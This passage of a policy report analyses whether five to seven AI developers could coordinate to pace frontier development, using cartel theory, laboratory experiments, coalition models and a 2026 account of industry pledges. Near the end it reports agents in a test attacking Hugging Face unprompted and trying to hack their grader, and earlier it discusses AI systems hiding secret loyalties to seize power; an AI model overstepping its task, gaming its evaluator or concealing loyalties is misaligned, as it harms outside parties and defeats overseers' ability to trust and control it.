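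Neither paper includes a decisive prize at the finish, but a simple calculation shows how one would affect restraint. Suppose n developers can hold back and eventually share a prize of 10 equally, with no risk. A developer that races ahead instead wins all 10, unless a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The risk of disaster deters it only if the probability is at least 1 − 1/n, the same expression as for price competition. This threshold is 50% with two developers and 86% with seven.

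If each developer also loses 20 in a disaster, as in the earlier example of firms that race at a loss, the required probability falls to 17% for two developers and 29% for seven. So how bad the developers think a disaster would be matters more here than their number. But each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, and a larger group is more likely to include one that thinks its system is safe.

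## What experiments and cartels show about numbers

Equations for repeated contests imply that restraint gets harder as a group grows, but they don't show when a small group becomes a large one. *A simple model of imperfect competition, where 4 are few and 6 are many* (Selten, 1973) puts the threshold between four and six. A group of five to seven developers would straddle that threshold.

### Why firms stay out of a cartel

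In Selten's model, firms can sign agreements that nobody can break, so the only difficulty is getting firms to join. First, each firm decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided. Next, each firm that takes part proposes a set of quotas, which are upper limits on output. A set of quotas binds a group of firms if every one of them has proposed it. Finally, all the firms learn the outcome and choose how much to sell. The firms have identical costs, and the price falls linearly as total output rises.

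A cartel keeps the price up by selling less, and a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at that higher price. Suppose a monopoly would earn 100. If one firm stays out while enough others form a cartel, the outsider sells half as much as the whole cartel and earns 25, however many members the cartel has. If all n firms join, each earns 100/n. With four firms, a firm earns 25 either way, but with five it earns 20 by joining and 25 by staying out.

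| Firms | Each firm's profit if all join | Profit from staying out alone | Each firm's profit with no cartel | Chance that a cartel forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 11 | 22% |
| 6 | 17 | 25 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 14 | 25 | 6 | 1.0% |

Seven firms would each earn more than twice as much in a full cartel as with no cartel, but each would rather let the other six form one. In Selten's solution, firms in groups of five or more therefore decide at random whether to join. The probability that each firm joins is 53% in a group of five, 19% in a group of six and 24% in a group of seven. A cartel is worth having only if at least four of the five, four of the six or five of the seven join, and that many rarely do.

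The figure of 1% depends on Selten's requirement that identical firms behave identically. Without it, a partial cartel can last in any of the larger groups. With seven firms, five would join and earn 6.7 each, while two would stay out and earn 11.1 each. Identical firms have no way to settle which two stay out. AI developers differ, so it might be obvious which would sign, for instance because some worry more about safety or are under more pressure from their governments. But in the seven-firm example, each member would gain only 7% compared with having no cartel, while each outsider would gain 78%.

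Agreeing that nobody is bound unless everybody signs would get all seven firms to sign if they expected the rule to be kept, because a firm that refused would earn 6 instead of 25. But once one firm had refused, the other six would earn 8 each by going ahead without it and only 6 by giving up, so a firm could refuse and expect them to go ahead.

Selten expected the dividing line to move with different costs or demand, so five is not a general threshold. The same kind of free-riding is likely in AI. A developer that stays out of a pause can win customers from those that joined, and even perfect verification wouldn't prevent this, because the developer hasn't broken any promise. But unlike an outsider to a price cartel, which only benefits from the members' restraint, a developer outside a pause is also exposed to the danger it creates by racing.

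### Markets in the laboratory

Economists can test directly how the number of firms affects coordination by asking volunteers, usually students, to act as firms and paying them according to their profits.

*Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000) tested a very simple market in which each participant named a price from 2 to 100 and whoever named the lowest earned that amount. Groups had two, three or four members, and the experimenters reshuffled them after each of ten rounds so that nobody could build trust with a particular rival. In theory everyone should name 2. Groups of three and four came close to that after some practice, but prices in groups of two stayed well above it.

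Arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose each rival is equally likely to name a number above or below 50. Someone who names 50 wins half the time against one rival, earning 25 on average. Against three rivals, that person wins one time in eight and earns about 6 on average. Average earnings from holding out for a good price fall quickly as rivals join, even if nobody is thinking about the future.

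In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler compared fixed groups of two, three, four and five firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs managed some collusion. Groups of three usually produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each act in their own interest. Groups of four and five never colluded, and many produced more than the theory predicts. A few drove the price almost down to cost.

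This doesn't contradict Selten, because his firms could negotiate and sign contracts, while the participants could only see one another's output. Economists call restraint without communication tacit collusion, and it seems to break down at about three firms.

Later work supports that view, with some qualifications. Engel (2007), in *How Much Collusion?*, pooled about 500 experimental settings from more than 100 papers and found that the amount of collusion depended on many features of a market besides the number of firms. For years it remained unclear whether three firms collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a pooled analysis with new experiments and found that collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. Most of this research stops at four or five firms, presumably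 because so little silent collusion remains by then, so it provides little evidence on whether seven developers would coordinate less well than five.

### What talking changes

Talking makes a large difference. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, set up markets with two, four, six and eight firms that competed on price. Some groups could exchange messages, though their promises were not binding, and others could not communicate.

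Groups of every size earned more when they could talk, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Pairs had less to gain because they could often keep prices up without talking, and talking helped the largest groups less. Participants used the messages to agree on a price and to settle quarrels after someone had undercut the rest. Groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters switched the messages off.

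So groups of about the size people expect in AI benefit most from talking, even though Selten's firms hardly ever form a cartel at that size. The two results are compatible because outsiders face different responses. In Selten's model, cartel members have to stick to their quotas while an outsider expands at their expense. In the experiment, the others could respond to an undercutter in the next round, so nobody could profit from their restraint for long. This suggests that a pledge to hold back only as long as the others do may keep more AI developers in than an unconditional pledge.

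The experiment is weaker evidence about how long such a pledge would last, because the participants had only small sums at stake and could see everyone's price after each round. A developer deciding whether to trust six rivals would have billions of dollars at stake and would know much less about what they were doing.

### Cartels and mergers

Real cartels had far more at stake. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed decades of research on them. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than a decade.

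Many cartels had more members than we would expect from Selten's model or the silent experiments. In *Market Structure and Price Collusion* (1977), Fraas and Greer examined 606 American price-fixing cases. The average number of firms was 16.7 and the median was 8, although the most common number was 4. Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between the number of members and how long a cartel lasted.

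They also found that cartels failed less often because of secret cheating than because new firms entered the market or members couldn't agree on how to adjust the terms when conditions changed. Both problems would be severe in AI. A price cartel in a mature industry might have to revise its terms every year or two, whereas a limit on AI training could be out of date after the next model.

Trade associations help explain how large cartels held together. An association gives rivals a reason to meet. It can also collect and check every member's sales figures, which makes secret discounts easier to detect. Hay and Kelley (1974), in *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies*, found that an association was involved in seven of the eight cases with more than 15 firms.

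The cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, did much the same with five members in the early 1990s, using a trade association as cover for its meetings. Each company reported its monthly sales to one of the others, Japan's Ajinomoto. A company that sold more than its share was supposed to make up for it by buying from those that had sold less. The members didn't need to trust each other much, because they could all see the sales figures and had a remedy short of a price war. AI developers would need equivalents of both the figures and the remedy. Reports of training compute might serve in place of sales figures, but it is harder to think of a way for a developer to give back a lead.

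This evidence comes mostly from cartels that were discovered, which is its main problem. The lysine cartel became public because an executive of one member, Archer Daniels Midland, talked to the FBI. A larger cartel has more people who might do that. If each member has a 3% chance of exposing the cartel in any year, the chance of exposure is 6% a year with two members, 22% with eight and 39% with sixteen. If there were equal numbers of cartels with two and eight members, investigators would catch almost four times as many of the larger ones each year. Two firms that kept prices high without speaking to each other would never appear in the records. The median of eight members among known cartels is therefore good evidence that eight firms can collude, but not that they do it as easily as three.

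Detection also distorts the figures on how long cartels last. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that an American cartel had at most a 13–17% chance of being caught in a given year. At a 15% annual chance, a cartel that never broke down on its own would last a little under seven years on average. An average life of five years may therefore partly reflect how quickly investigators catch cartels.

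One way around the problem is to study places where cartels were legal and had less reason to hide. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) examines Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990. It estimates that cartels, once formed, tended to persist, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. Collusion may be much more durable than the American court records suggest, at least where firms can negotiate openly.

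Merger cases give a different picture, because they concern firms that don't negotiate. When two companies want to merge, the European Commission considers whether the remaining firms could collude tacitly. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011), in *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, analysed 62 mergers and found that the Commission almost never expected tacit collusion among more than two firms, and expected it between two only if their market shares were similar. These cases are evidence of what officials expected rather than of what firms did. Still, the officials had access to company documents, and they reached about the same number as the experiments without communication.

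If AI developers behaved like these firms, five to seven would be too many to show restraint without talking to each other, but not too many to negotiate an agreement and monitor it. The comparison is imperfect because care in developing a model is harder to define and check than a price.

### People in an idealised AI race

Two experiments from 2026 replaced prices with a choice between safe and unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them, each playing a company in a technological race. In all, 340 people completed the experiment.

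In every round, each company chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced it by one step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. The winner then risked losing everything it had earned. That risk was the share of its moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's group.

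People chose the unsafe move more than half the time in all three groups. The table compares this with what some simple strategies would earn on average in a nine-round race, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival that is always safe | Unsafe moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
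| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careless companies do far worse than two careful ones. But a single unsafe move is enough to take the whole prize from a careful rival, and even at the 90% maximum, one unsafe move in nine brings a risk of only 10%. This probably explains much of the carelessness. The game is also harsher than most markets, where a lead of half a step wouldn't win the whole prize. When the maximum is 10%, the pair loses nothing by racing, so that group didn't face a dilemma.

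Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group later.

Analysis of the data afterwards found that people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. For someone who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of switching to unsafe by about 1.8, which would turn an even chance into 65%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was only 1.3 and could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.057).

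The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third when both players had just played safe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis for the next experiment.

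The experiment also can't show an effect of numbers, because every race had two players.

### Races between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing the same game with the human data. It also reconstructed the predictions of an evolutionary model of the game, in which 99%, 98% and 2% of moves would be unsafe at the three levels of risk. People's moves were far from this pattern, so equilibrium calculations may be a poor guide to how sharply real players respond to danger.

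The language models differed greatly. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini models 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%. People also varied much more than the copies of any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 typical patterns of play, the people's races included all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

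They then ran 180 races with three, four or five players. Only two small OpenAI models took part, each playing against copies of itself.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. Pham and colleagues rightly do not treat this as an effect of group size. The players divide a fixed sum in each round, so adding players also changes how much each one earns by playing safe. If everyone plays safe, each player earns a third of a unit per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses a fifth of a unit in a group of five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

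The instructions mattered far more than the number of players. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Going from three players to five changed it by at most 11 points. It also isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These races are therefore weak evidence about how language models behave, and they tell us even less about companies.

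### When everyone shares the loss

In the race experiments, a careless company's disaster harms nobody else. This assumption comes from the earlier model by Han and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) explains that in that model only the participants that took risks lose their gains. The price experiments include no disaster. The catastrophe that worries many AI researchers, however, would also hit careful developers.

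Research on climate change comes closer to that. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave 30 groups of six students €40 each. Students could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they all kept what they had left. If it didn't, the whole group had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

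At 90%, a student who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded, while one who expected the group to fail and paid nothing kept an average of €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. The students couldn't talk, and price-setters in silent groups of that size would probably succeed much less often than half the time. But half is still a poor success rate for avoiding a disaster that almost everyone in the group could see coming.

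Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let groups of ten make nonbinding proposals and pledges. When the players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster, they nearly always contributed enough. When they knew only the range the required amount fell in, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be harmed cooperation much less.

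This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, and a developer can always hope that its next model will fall short of that threshold. It also suggests that agreeing on a definite limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, could matter more than having two fewer developers. Neither climate experiment varied group size, though, so they don't directly compare groups of five and seven.

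## Bargaining among one, two, three and seven developers

To agree on a limit, developers must also settle how much each gives up, and they can fail to do so even when all of them would gain from a deal. Their number determines what each can do instead of accepting. If there are two, each can only refuse. If there are three, each can also make a separate deal with one of the others, and if there are seven, one can stay out while the other six slow down.

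### One developer

A single developer has nobody to race or bargain with. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argued more generally that a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies may not be able to. He added that it could be good, bad or neutral.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging the Western developers into one project, which would leave two in the world if China kept its own. It finds that the merger could make the race between them better or worse. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead, making it less risky for the US to pause later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The US government might also find it politically harder to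 stop a project it had created to beat China, even at the crucial moment.

The merger's effect on model theft is just as unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and would probably get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects the merger to do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have both the means and a stronger motive to steal the models.

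Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers sell good models cheaply because they would otherwise lose customers. A single project could promise to do the same, but it could break that promise and stay in business. One possible compromise is a single project that only trains and tests the underlying models, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them.

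Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, while AI systems that replaced those people might obey one leader without question. The systems might also be secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that trained them, and hide it until the army was using them. If only one project had AI this capable, nobody outside it would have the expertise to find the secret loyalty, and the army and the government would depend on the same supplier. A second developer could audit the first one's systems and offer an alternative. Forethought still considers a handful of developers worrying, but this argument is mostly about the difference between one and two, and a seventh would presumably add little.

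Whether a single project is better therefore depends on whether tyranny or a race is the greater danger. Forethought's researchers put the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%. In Gan's baseline, the first rival raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 53%. Someone who believed Gan's figures could reasonably accept a considerable risk of tyranny to avoid a race, but would have much less reason to if they shared Forethought's estimate.

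A merger also moves some of the bargaining inside the project, where teams can still compete for chips and promotion. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as work in progress, examines a project run jointly by several governments. That would come closer to having one developer for the whole world, but the governments would have to agree on who controls the project.

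### Two developers

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, two developers get 2 each by racing and 3 each by pacing. If one can pay the other, they can pace and divide the total of 6, and any division that gives each more than 2 is better for both than racing. Neither has another group to join for a better deal.

They still have to agree on how to divide the 6. A leader might demand 3.9 and leave its rival 2.1, which is better than racing but may seem insulting. Patience can make agreement harder. A developer that cares about the distant future has more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for good terms, because it will live with them for longer.

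With two developers, each has a veto, and if one breaks the agreement, the other knows who did it. But there is no third developer to mediate or to replace one that leaves. A government or an evaluator such as METR can mediate, since it can carry proposals and check figures without training models. The lack of a replacement is the larger problem, because if one developer leaves for good, the other has nobody to make an agreement with.

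### Three developers and the core

With three developers, two can make a deal that excludes the third. Suppose a developer gains nothing alone, any two can gain a total of 6 by cooperating, and all three can gain a total of 8. The gain might come from pooling chips and research, which the cooperating developers needn't share with an outsider.

An equal division of the 8 gives each developer 2.67. Developers A and B can do better by leaving and taking 3 each. C, now left with nothing, can offer B 4 and keep 2. A can then offer C 3 and keep 3. That leaves B with nothing, so B can make its own offer, and the cycle can go on indefinitely.

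Economists call a division safe if no group could do better for all its members by leaving, and the set of safe divisions is the core. To be safe here, a division has to give every pair at least 6:

A + B ≥ 6, A + C ≥ 6, B + C ≥ 6

Adding these up counts each developer's share twice, so 2(A + B + C) ≥ 18, and the total must be at least 9. The developers have only 8, so the core is empty. If the total were 9, the only safe division would give each developer 3. If it were more than 9, many divisions would be safe.

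The core became part of an argument in economics about the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever has the legal rights at the start. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued that the theorem can fail with three parties. Their example has two factories, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. Coase restated their figures in his reply, *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*.

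| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A $3,000, B $8,000, C $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The laundry and the two factories earn the most together when the laundry pays both factories to close. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) gives a general test for whether three parties can reach a stable agreement. Together they must earn at least half the sum of what the three pairs could earn. Here half that sum is $41,000, which is more than the three can earn together, so the core is empty, meaning that under any agreement some pair can do better by leaving.

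Coase accepted the arithmetic but disagreed with the conclusion. He worked through several rounds in which pairs repeatedly broke their deals and made new ones, and found that average profits settled at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three would earn more by sharing the $40,000. To ensure that nobody gained by leaving that agreement, they could sign a contract under which a factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000, and the laundry would pay $20,000 to either factory if it made a separate deal with the other.

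AI developers would find such a contract harder to arrange. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement between competitors to slow down, and no court has authority over every developer in the United States and China. Reputation might partly replace the contract's penalties. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a three-way deal can last if each agreement a firm breaks makes its next agreement costly enough, though they add that the firms won't necessarily reach the deal.

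Clear legal rights can also solve the problem. If the factories in the example had to pay for the damage, the laundry could make them close, because their smoke costs it $16,000 and the most they could earn together is $15,000. Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, found that people bargaining in a laboratory reached more wasteful agreements and cycled through proposals more often when the core was empty, especially when rights were poorly defined. The right to develop AI at full speed, whatever the risk to others, is poorly defined too, which suggests that liability rules could make an agreement easier even if nobody ever sued.

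Coase also thought it a mistake to pay so much attention to a world where bargaining is free. Callen and Aivazian (2003) replied in *The Core, Transaction Costs, and the Coase Theorem* that bargaining costs can make the problem worse. In their algebra, which Guzzini and Palestrini reproduce, this happens if a three-way deal costs more than one and a half times as much to arrange as a two-way deal. Bargaining costs help if they are the same for both. If any deal in the AI example costs 2 to arrange, each pair has 4 to share and all three have 6, so an equal three-way split gives each developer 2 and no pair can do better. But a third developer would probably bring another set of lawyers and inspections, and perhaps another government, so the unfavourable case seems at least as likely.

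The empty core matters most for deals whose benefits the members can keep to themselves. A pause also gives some of its added safety to developers that stay out. If two developers leave a three-way pause to form their own, they lose the third's restraint and gain little in return. Each developer is more tempted to leave by itself while the other two keep pausing.

### Seven developers

Seven developers can form 21 pairs and 127 groups of all sizes, counting single developers and the full seven. An agreement among all seven is stable only if none of the 126 smaller groups would do better by leaving it. With three developers, there are only six such groups. If the developers are identical, the test is simple, because an equal division is stable as long as no smaller group would gain more per member.

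In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studied treaties between countries using simple payoffs that also work for a pause. Suppose a developer loses 8 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 3. A developer that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 5. If all seven restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 7 × 3 − 8 = 13.

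| Developers showing restraint | Gain for each of them | Gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 7 | 13 | – |

A breakaway group cannot match the 13 that each developer gets in the full agreement if the developers outside the group stop restraining themselves. But a developer that leaves alone gets 18 if the other six keep restraining themselves. Those six still get 10 each if they continue and nothing if they end the agreement, so a threat to end it is not very credible.

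The agreement is stable once only three developers remain in it. As in a pair, each member stays because it knows the agreement would end if it left. The other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider won't join either, since it would get 4 instead of 9. The total gain is 39, compared with 91 if all seven took part, and the four outsiders get 36 of it.

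With five developers, three would still restrain themselves and two would stay out, so in this example going from five developers to seven only adds two free riders.

### Why the stable group is often small

How many developers take part depends on how much each one's restraint helps the others. In the next table, the cost stays at 8 and only the benefit changes.

| Benefit to each developer | Size of stable group | Total gain | Total gain if all seven took part |
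|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 91 |
| 5 | 2 | 54 | 189 |

All seven developers take part only when there is hardly anything to gain. When restraint is very valuable, it is worthwhile for just two developers to take part, so the others can safely leave it to them. Barrett found the same pattern for treaties. For some problems even three countries are too many for full cooperation, while for others 200 would be few enough, but the gains are then small. Barrett's earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found in two models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

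Theories of cartels also predict small stable groups. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled a cartel that sets the price while the firms outside it sell as much as they like at that price. They call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, a stable cartel always exists. In their worked example, with four or more firms, only a cartel of three is stable. With seven firms, their equations imply that the three members earn about 5% more than with no cartel, and the four outsiders about 10% more. If all seven joined, each would earn a third more than with no cartel.

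These two different problems both lead to a group of three by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen. In Selten's cartel model, described in the previous section, the stable group was five of seven. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small groups comes from examples with particular equations, not from a general proof.

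The result also changes if developers look further ahead. Suppose six of the seven restrain themselves and one of the six considers leaving. It would get 15 if the other five carried on. But five isn't a stable number, so others would leave too until only three remained, and the first to leave would end up with 9, less than the 10 it gets by staying. Six developers can therefore keep the agreement going if each expects that leaving would unravel it, and the total gain is 78 instead of 39. The seventh still does best by staying out. This result is much more hopeful, but it requires all six companies to expect the same collapse, though none of them has seen it happen.

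### Holdouts, thresholds and penalties

Six developers could also pay the seventh to join. The seventh would then get 13 instead of 18, before any payment, while each of the other six would gain 3. If each of the six paid it 1, all seven would be better off. But any of the six could then threaten to leave unless it was also paid. If all seven insisted on the 18 that a lone outsider gets, they would need 126, and the full agreement produces only 91.

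Requiring a minimum number of members can stop some of this. The developers could agree that nobody is bound until, say, five have signed, which makes each of those five indispensable. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* examines countries that choose such a threshold before deciding whether to sign. It finds that they form a partial group, held together by the threshold. But if the group falls one short, its members may ignore the rule, as in a cartel, because four developers in the example above would still get 4 each by continuing.

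Penalties for outsiders are more reliable if someone can impose them. In the example, staying out is always worth 5 more than joining, as long as the others carry on, so a penalty above 5 would bring in all seven developers. Barrett thinks this is an important difference between the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which has no such penalty. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the equivalent might be a refusal by chip makers or large customers to deal with developers outside the agreement, although a developer with its own chips and a supportive government could resist that for a long time.

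Barrett warned against applying his theory to companies too quickly, because companies can have their contracts enforced in court if cooperation is legal, and may be unable to negotiate openly if it is not. A government that made an agreement between AI developers legal and enforceable would therefore change the problem more than a merger that reduced the number of developers from seven to five.

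### Are two great powers safer than five?

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether the world is more stable with two great powers or with several. Kenneth Waltz argued for two in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). In his view, two great powers watch each other closely, so they are less likely to misjudge who threatens them. They also rely on their own weapons, so losing an ally matters less.

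The same year, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued for a larger number of major powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Five countries have ten relationships, while two have only one. With more relationships, each country can give less attention to any single quarrel, and its opponent on one issue may be its partner on another. A country that sees another one arming can't assume that all the weapons are meant for use against it. Deutsch and Singer nevertheless expected multipolar systems to break down eventually.

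In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), Morton Kaplan had already written that a balance of power needs at least five major countries. They have to be willing to change allies, oppose any country that threatens to dominate, and stop fighting before they destroy one of the others. With only three, two can combine to eliminate the third, which resembles the problem of the breakaway pair.

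History doesn't clearly support any of these numbers. Europe had five great powers when a long period without a general war began in 1815, and five or six when it ended in 1914. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but nuclear weapons may explain that better than there being only two superpowers. In a 1972 study of wars between 1820 and 1965, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that concentration of power in fewer countries went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. The relationship shouldn't have reversed if number alone decided the outcome.

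The word "stable" also has different meanings in this comparison. Waltz's two powers could avoid a major war while building weapons as fast as they could, and he considered their reliance on their own strength an advantage. The equivalent in AI would be a race in which two developers might stay in front for years without attacking each other or slowing down. Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention may apply better, since a laboratory with six rivals has less reason to respond to every move by one of them. But a laboratory that can see who is ahead from a single ranking hardly needs to divide its attention.

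### When developers are unequal

Most of these models treat developers as identical, but differences in size can make a group behave as if it had fewer members. In the example of the empty core, any pair could secure 6. Suppose A is much stronger than B and C, so that A can secure 6 with either of them, but B and C can secure only 2 without it. All three together still have 8. Half the sum of the pairs' values is now 7, which is less than 8, so the core is no longer empty. If A gets 5 and the others get 1.5 each, no pair can do better by leaving. A's share in such stable divisions can be anything from 4 to 6. B and C have no good alternative to dealing with A, so the endless exchange of offers stops.

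Inequality among developers can also help with a pause. Keep the cost of restraint at 8, but suppose that two leaders account for most of the danger, so that each leader's restraint gives every developer 7.5 and restraint by each of the other five gives every developer 1.2. If all seven restrain themselves, each still receives benefits of 21, as with seven equal developers. If just the two leaders restrain themselves, they get 7 each and the others get 15 each. Neither leader would leave the agreement, because the other would then stop restraining itself too. The total gain is 89 out of a possible 91, compared with 39 when three of seven equal developers restrained themselves.

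Proposals for climate talks have used similar reasoning. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters instead of every member of the United Nations. It argues that emissions would still fall even if those talks produced two or three competing treaties.

The AI example optimistically assumes that restraint costs a leader no more than anyone else, although a leader has more customers to lose. If the cost grew in proportion to the benefit, a pause by the two leaders alone would cost each of them 20 and give each only 15, so they would need the smaller developers to join or compensate them. Even with equal costs, there is a worse stable outcome in which one leader and one small developer restrain themselves and gain 0.7 each. The other leader stays out and gets 8.7, more than it would get by joining them. Both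 leaders would prefer to be the one that stays out, so each has a reason to delay.

Unequal developers may also disagree about what kind of limit to adopt. A leader would prefer a freeze that keeps everyone where they are. A developer ten months behind would prefer a ceiling on capability, which wouldn't restrict it until it had caught up and would take away the leader's advantage. Two leaders a week apart have much less to disagree about, so they could probably reach agreement more easily with each other than with the other five.

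## The attempts to coordinate in 2026, and who would have to take part

In September 2026 the heads of the two leading developers publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a joint document at the White House that committed them to audits but did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

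The idea got its name from an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that appeared in July. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The government's policy at the time was a voluntary review of frontier models before release, under an executive order of 2 June (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

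In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

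By pacing he did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, each with more participants than the one before:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
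2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

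On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, during training and afterwards.
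2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
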